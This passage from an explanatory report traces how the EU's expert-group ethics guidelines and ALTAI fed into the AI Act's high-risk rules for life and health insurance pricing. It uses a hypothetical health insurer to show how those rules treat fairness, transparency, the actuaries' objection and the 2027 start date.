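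ALTAI kept the seven requirements but reorganised and rewrote the questions. Organisations should now assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, including discrimination, before starting the main list. A prototype web tool charts an organisation's answers under each requirement and suggests improvements.

### A health insurer fills in the list

A hypothetical insurer sells voluntary health cover in a country where it may vary premiums by health. Of its 10,000 customers, 1,000 have a chronic illness or disability and cost it an average of 2,400 euros each a year, while the other 9,000 cost an average of 800 euros each. Its model predicts these costs from age, occupation, pharmacy purchases and phone step counts. Overheads and profit aside, the insurer charges each group what it costs to cover.

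Under the fairness requirement, the insurer has to say which definition of fairness it uses, whether it considered others, and how it measures the result. It also has to say whether it consulted the people affected, such as representatives of people with disabilities. The model passes if fairness means that premiums match expected costs, but fails if it means that illness should not triple the price of cover. The insurer could instead charge everyone 960 euros. Healthy customers would then pay 160 euros more and the others 1,440 less.

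ALTAI is useful here because it makes the insurer notice that it is making a choice. But the insurer can consult a disability organisation, ignore the advice, answer yes to the question about consultation and keep charging 2,400 euros. Insurance Europe did not get its statement on risk-based pricing into the Guidelines, but an insurer using ALTAI can still define fairness as risk-based pricing.

The privacy questions include whether the insurer uses sensitive personal data, whether it has assessed the risks to data protection, and whether people can withdraw their consent. Staff who answer them carefully may realise that pharmacy purchases reveal illnesses that customers never declared. EU data protection law makes some of these safeguards compulsory. But ALTAI has no question about the price customers pay after they withdraw their step counts. If the insurer assumes that anyone who does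 so is unhealthy, the opt-out problem returns.

On transparency, the insurer must say whether it can trace the data and model behind a premium, and whether it has explained the system's decisions to users. ALTAI distinguishes users from "subjects", the people a system affects. The users of a pricing model are arguably the insurer's own underwriters. The insurer could train them well, answer yes, and still leave customers with no idea why they pay more than their neighbours. It must also say whether subjects know that an algorithm made the decision, but knowing this doesn't tell them why the price is high.

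Finally, the accountability questions cover independent audits, ways for outsiders to report bias, and redress for people the system harms. An insurer that has never let anyone else examine its model would have to admit this in its answers. But ALTAI has no pass mark, and the insurer need not show its answers to anyone. A customer who pays 2,400 euros cannot use a bad answer to demand a lower premium, because that would require a law limiting what the insurer may charge.

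## From the group's advice to the AI Act's rules on insurance

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not limit what an insurer may charge either. It classes AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals as high-risk, a category that carries binding duties before and during use. Ordinary motor and home insurance pricing is not included. The Commission said it derived these duties from the Guidelines, but national governments added insurance to the high-risk list after the expert group had disbanded.

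### What the group asked lawmakers to do

Many of the 33 Recommendations concern skills, research, data and investment. In the part on regulation, the group asks the EU to match the strictness of a rule to the likelihood and severity of the harm, and to take a precautionary approach where a risk is unacceptable. The group also proposes a comprehensive mapping of relevant EU laws, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported.

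For private-sector systems that could significantly affect people's lives, the group wanted the EU to consider a compulsory assessment covering fundamental rights, along with traceability, audits and redress. ALTAI covered much the same things a year later, but as a voluntary list.

The group was firmer on scoring than it had been in April. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a list of highlights from an organisation founded by members of the group, starts with a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals, then turns to disproportionate mass surveillance and commercial surveillance. The experts also spoke out against lethal weapons, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. So within three months the group had returned, in a text addressed to governments, to two of the subjects on which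 Metzinger had wanted red lines: citizen scoring and autonomous weapons.

In its discussion of liability, the group asks whether compensation rules need to be backed by compulsory insurance. This question, like Wendling's remarks on driverless cars, is about insuring AI rather than how insurers set premiums.

The group's last document, the Sectoral Considerations of 23 July 2020, did not cover insurance, so it provides no evidence about insurance customers. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE summarised it as concluding that Europeans were already "well protected from potential harm or discrimination" and that the main obstacles were missing skills, data and infrastructure. That reading is in tension with the group's request to consider new regulation.

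### From guidelines to a bill

On the day the group published the Guidelines, the Commission issued a communication that supported the seven key requirements and encouraged companies to use them. The Commission also stressed that they created no new legal obligations.

In its White Paper of 19 February 2020, the Commission moved towards binding rules. It found that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. It therefore proposed duties for high-risk uses, covering training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight.

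Under the White Paper, a use of AI would normally be high-risk only if it was in a sector where significant risks were to be expected and the use itself was also risky. The White Paper listed healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples of such sectors. Unless the Commission added finance, a life insurer's pricing model would probably not have met the first condition, however harsh its effects on customers.

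The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 replaced the two tests with a list of specific uses, Annex III, which included credit scoring but not insurance. The Commission wrote in the accompanying memorandum that the requirements for high-risk systems were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG". This is the best evidence that the group's work shaped the binding part of the law. The Commission has also called that work "central" to its approach to AI, but this is weaker evidence because it was praising its own advisers, not explaining a particular draft.

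The final Act mentions the group in places that impose no duties. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements, which should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes that draw on the EU's ethics guidelines. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an article under which everyone who develops or uses AI would have to make their best efforts to follow six principles, close copies of the first six requirements, but the final text does not include it.

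Other similarities between the Act and the group's advice are weaker evidence of its influence. The Act grades its rules by risk, as the group had recommended, but Germany's Data Ethics Commission also proposed a five-level risk scale in October 2019, and EU product law already treated dangerous products more strictly. The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by or for public authorities, while the final Act bans it for companies too. The group had warned about social scoring by companies in its 2019 Guidelines, but Parliament and the national governments both asked for the wider ban during the negotiations, and either could have reached the idea without the group.

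### What became binding

The Act distinguishes the provider of a system, who develops it, from the deployer, who uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both. Six of the seven requirements have at least a partial counterpart among its duties:

| Key requirement | Main binding articles | What this means for a high-risk pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Trained staff can understand the model's output and override it |
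| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | The insurer manages risks and keeps the model accurate and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | The data are relevant and representative; privacy is mostly left to data protection law |
| Transparency | 12, 13, 26, 86 | The system keeps logs, and customers can learn of its use and get an explanation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 27 | The insurer checks for bias and assesses effects on rights |
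| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Voluntary codes under Article 95 |
| Accountability | 11, 17, 43 | The insurer documents the model, manages its quality and assesses its compliance |

The AI Act weakened the group's advice on fairness more than any other part. Article 10 requires a provider to look for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, but the Act does not define a fair premium. The hypothetical health insurer that charges chronically ill customers 2,400 euros and everyone else 800 can examine its data, find that its prices match expected costs, and keep the prices.

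Customers gain more on transparency. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. That would help the customer in Wendling's example who pays more than a neighbour, provided the policy is health or life cover and the difference counts as significant. Insurance Europe had accepted a similar level of explanation.

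Article 27 names life and health insurers and lenders among the private companies that must assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, insurers will have to use it and send the results to the authority that supervises them.

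One possible method comes from a note that Alessandro Mantelero wrote for the Commission's research ethics team. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates the risk to each right separately, from low to very high, and does not average the ratings. An insurer using it could not use excellent data security to offset a very high risk of excluding sick people. But the note is advice for researchers seeking EU funds, not official guidance for insurers, and even a bad rating would not oblige an insurer to lower a premium.

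Insurers will still largely assess themselves, as they would with ALTAI. The provider of an insurance pricing system can check its own compliance without an outside certifier. Unlike ALTAI, the Act requires the provider to keep a technical file, sign a declaration and answer to the financial supervisor if the declaration is wrong. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

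### How insurance got onto the list

Slovenia, which chaired the EU governments' negotiations in late 2021, added insurance to the list that November. Its text covered premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment for any kind of insurance. The governments' common position of December 2022 narrowed this to risk assessment and pricing for people in life and health insurance, and exempted systems that small firms built for their own use.

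In June 2023 the Parliament proposed to cover AI that influences decisions on who is eligible for health and life insurance. The final Act uses the governments' wording, but without the exemption for small firms.

The Act covers life and health insurance because, according to Recital 58, badly designed systems can damage people's livelihoods and lead to financial exclusion and discrimination, with serious consequences for life and health. The recital does not explain why other types of insurance are left out. The most likely reason is that losing health cover can mean losing treatment, whereas an expensive home policy is rarely as serious. That reason applies less clearly to motor insurance, which is compulsory, because a driver who cannot afford it may be unable to get to work.

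### Four pricing models

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the rule should work. Applied to four typical models, they give these results:

| Pricing model | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Life: uses age, health and family history to accept applicants and set terms | Yes | It assesses a person's risk for life cover |
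| Health: predicts yearly medical costs and adds a margin | Yes | It prices health cover, even if everyone in a risk group pays the same |
| Motor: uses past claims and a driving score | No | The rule does not extend to motor insurance |
| Home: uses postcode and building type | No | The rule does not extend to home insurance |

The life insurance model would be high-risk even if an underwriter approved every premium. The European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose and treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from that classification. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, so this model could not qualify.

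A tool used to decide whether to pay a health insurance claim is outside the rule, because the final text dropped claims assessment, which Slovenia's version had included. As a result, a model that leads an insurer to refuse to cover a 10,000-euro operation may not be high-risk, even though one that raises a premium by 10 euros is. A separate fraud detection system is also outside the rule, but an insurer cannot exempt a pricing model by adding a fraud check to it.

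The draft includes long-term care insurance, personal pensions and credit life policies, which repay a loan if the borrower dies. It also counts accident and sickness cover as health insurance, so Insurance Europe's example of disability insurance for miners would probably be high-risk.

That last point may bring part of motor insurance back into scope, because many motor policies also cover the driver's own injuries, which looks like accident insurance. A model used to price only damage to cars and liability to others is clearly out of scope, but the draft does not address a single model used to price all of this cover together.

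The draft is also unclear about insurance-based investment products. It excludes them, but it defines life insurance by reference to an EU list that includes policies linked to investment funds. An insurer that sells savings policies with a death benefit could reasonably be unsure which passage applies.

A separate ban on social scoring covers every kind of insurance. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists social scoring as one of nine banned practices. The ban has applied since February 2025 and prohibits scoring people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.

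Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, an insurer may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to raise someone's life insurance premium. A motor insurer may charge more for dangerous driving recorded by a telematics device if the increase is proportionate to the risk. A driving score like AXA Drive's could therefore lawfully affect a motor premium. A life insurer that based premiums on the contents of customers' shopping baskets would run a serious legal risk.

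### The actuaries' objection

All of this assumes the pricing model is an AI system. Many insurers set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas that typically start from a base price and multiply it by a factor for each characteristic. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the reply of the Actuarial Association of Europe, which wants the Commission to confirm that GLMs, mortality tables and other transparent methods are not AI.

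The actuaries' objection to the definition has merit. The Act defines AI partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of simple regression. A mortality table that a clerk could look up by hand would hardly count as AI. But the draft's example of a high-risk life insurance system relies on mortality tables, and the draft doesn't specify how much else the system must do to qualify.

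Transparency is a weaker reason for an exemption. A GLM could start from 800 euros and multiply by three for chronic illness. The calculation is easy to follow, but the customer still has to pay 2,400 euros. Lawmakers may have been worried about exclusion from health cover, which a simple formula can cause as easily as a neural network. An exemption would also encourage insurers to keep simple models, which may make their decisions easier to explain but would leave their customers without the Act's protections.

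The association also wants classification to depend on a system's autonomy instead of the line of business. The Commission has little room to agree, because the Act names life and health insurance and guidelines cannot change the Act. The association also asks that approval by an insurer's actuarial function count as human oversight. EU insurance law requires insurers to have this function, which gives an opinion on their overall underwriting policy. That opinion could form part of oversight, but it does not replace someone who can notice and correct a strange premium for one applicant.

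### Guidelines and deadlines in December 2026

The Act required the Commission to publish the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The draft came out on 19 May, after what Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* calls "various delays". The consultation closed on 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none has been found as of early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

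The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including insurance.

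One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Under the Act, a company that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Without those standards, an insurer has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "representative" requires. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

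The European Commission notes that the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that a financial institution puts into service before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. A health insurer that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would bind a competitor launching the same model a month later. If updating a model with new claims data counts as a significant change, most pricing models will soon come under the rules, since insurers update them regularly.

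### The insurance supervisor's route

The AI HLEG's ideas reached motor and home insurance mainly through EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors. EIOPA set up its own expert group on digital ethics, which published governance principles for AI in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The experts adapted the AI HLEG's Guidelines to insurance. AXA also had a member in this group, its chief data scientist Marcin Detyniecki. As with Wendling, no document has been found that credits him with a particular passage.

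The six principles are proportionality; fairness and non-discrimination; transparency and explainability; human oversight; data governance and record-keeping; and robustness and performance. Proportionality, the main addition, means that an insurer should first assess how much harm a use could do and then choose its safeguards. A chatbot that gives out opening hours therefore needs fewer safeguards than a model that prices health insurance.

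The experts also covered pricing in more detail than the AI HLEG had. They advised insurers to consider people who might lose access to socially important cover, and to limit the harm from rating factors such as credit scores. They also opposed some kinds of price optimisation, in which an insurer estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. If two drivers each cost an insurer 600 euros a year and it charges one of them 700 because she never compares prices, the extra 100 euros is not based on risk. An insurer can therefore give up this practice and still defend risk-based pricing, although it loses some profit.

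The principles were voluntary and represented the experts' views, not EIOPA's. In August 2025 EIOPA issued its own opinion to national supervisors on insurance AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems, and covers fairness, data, documentation, explanations, human oversight and robustness. It creates no new duties, but a supervisor can use it when deciding whether a motor insurer has met existing ones, such as the duty to act fairly and in customers' best interests.

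This gives some support to Wendling's call for standards that bind all insurers, since the underlying law also applies to competitors. But neither the opinion nor the Act's high-risk rules list forbidden pricing variables, so an insurer that gives up a lawful variable on its own still risks adverse selection. In August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors are applying it. The Act's duties for life and health insurers begin about four months later.
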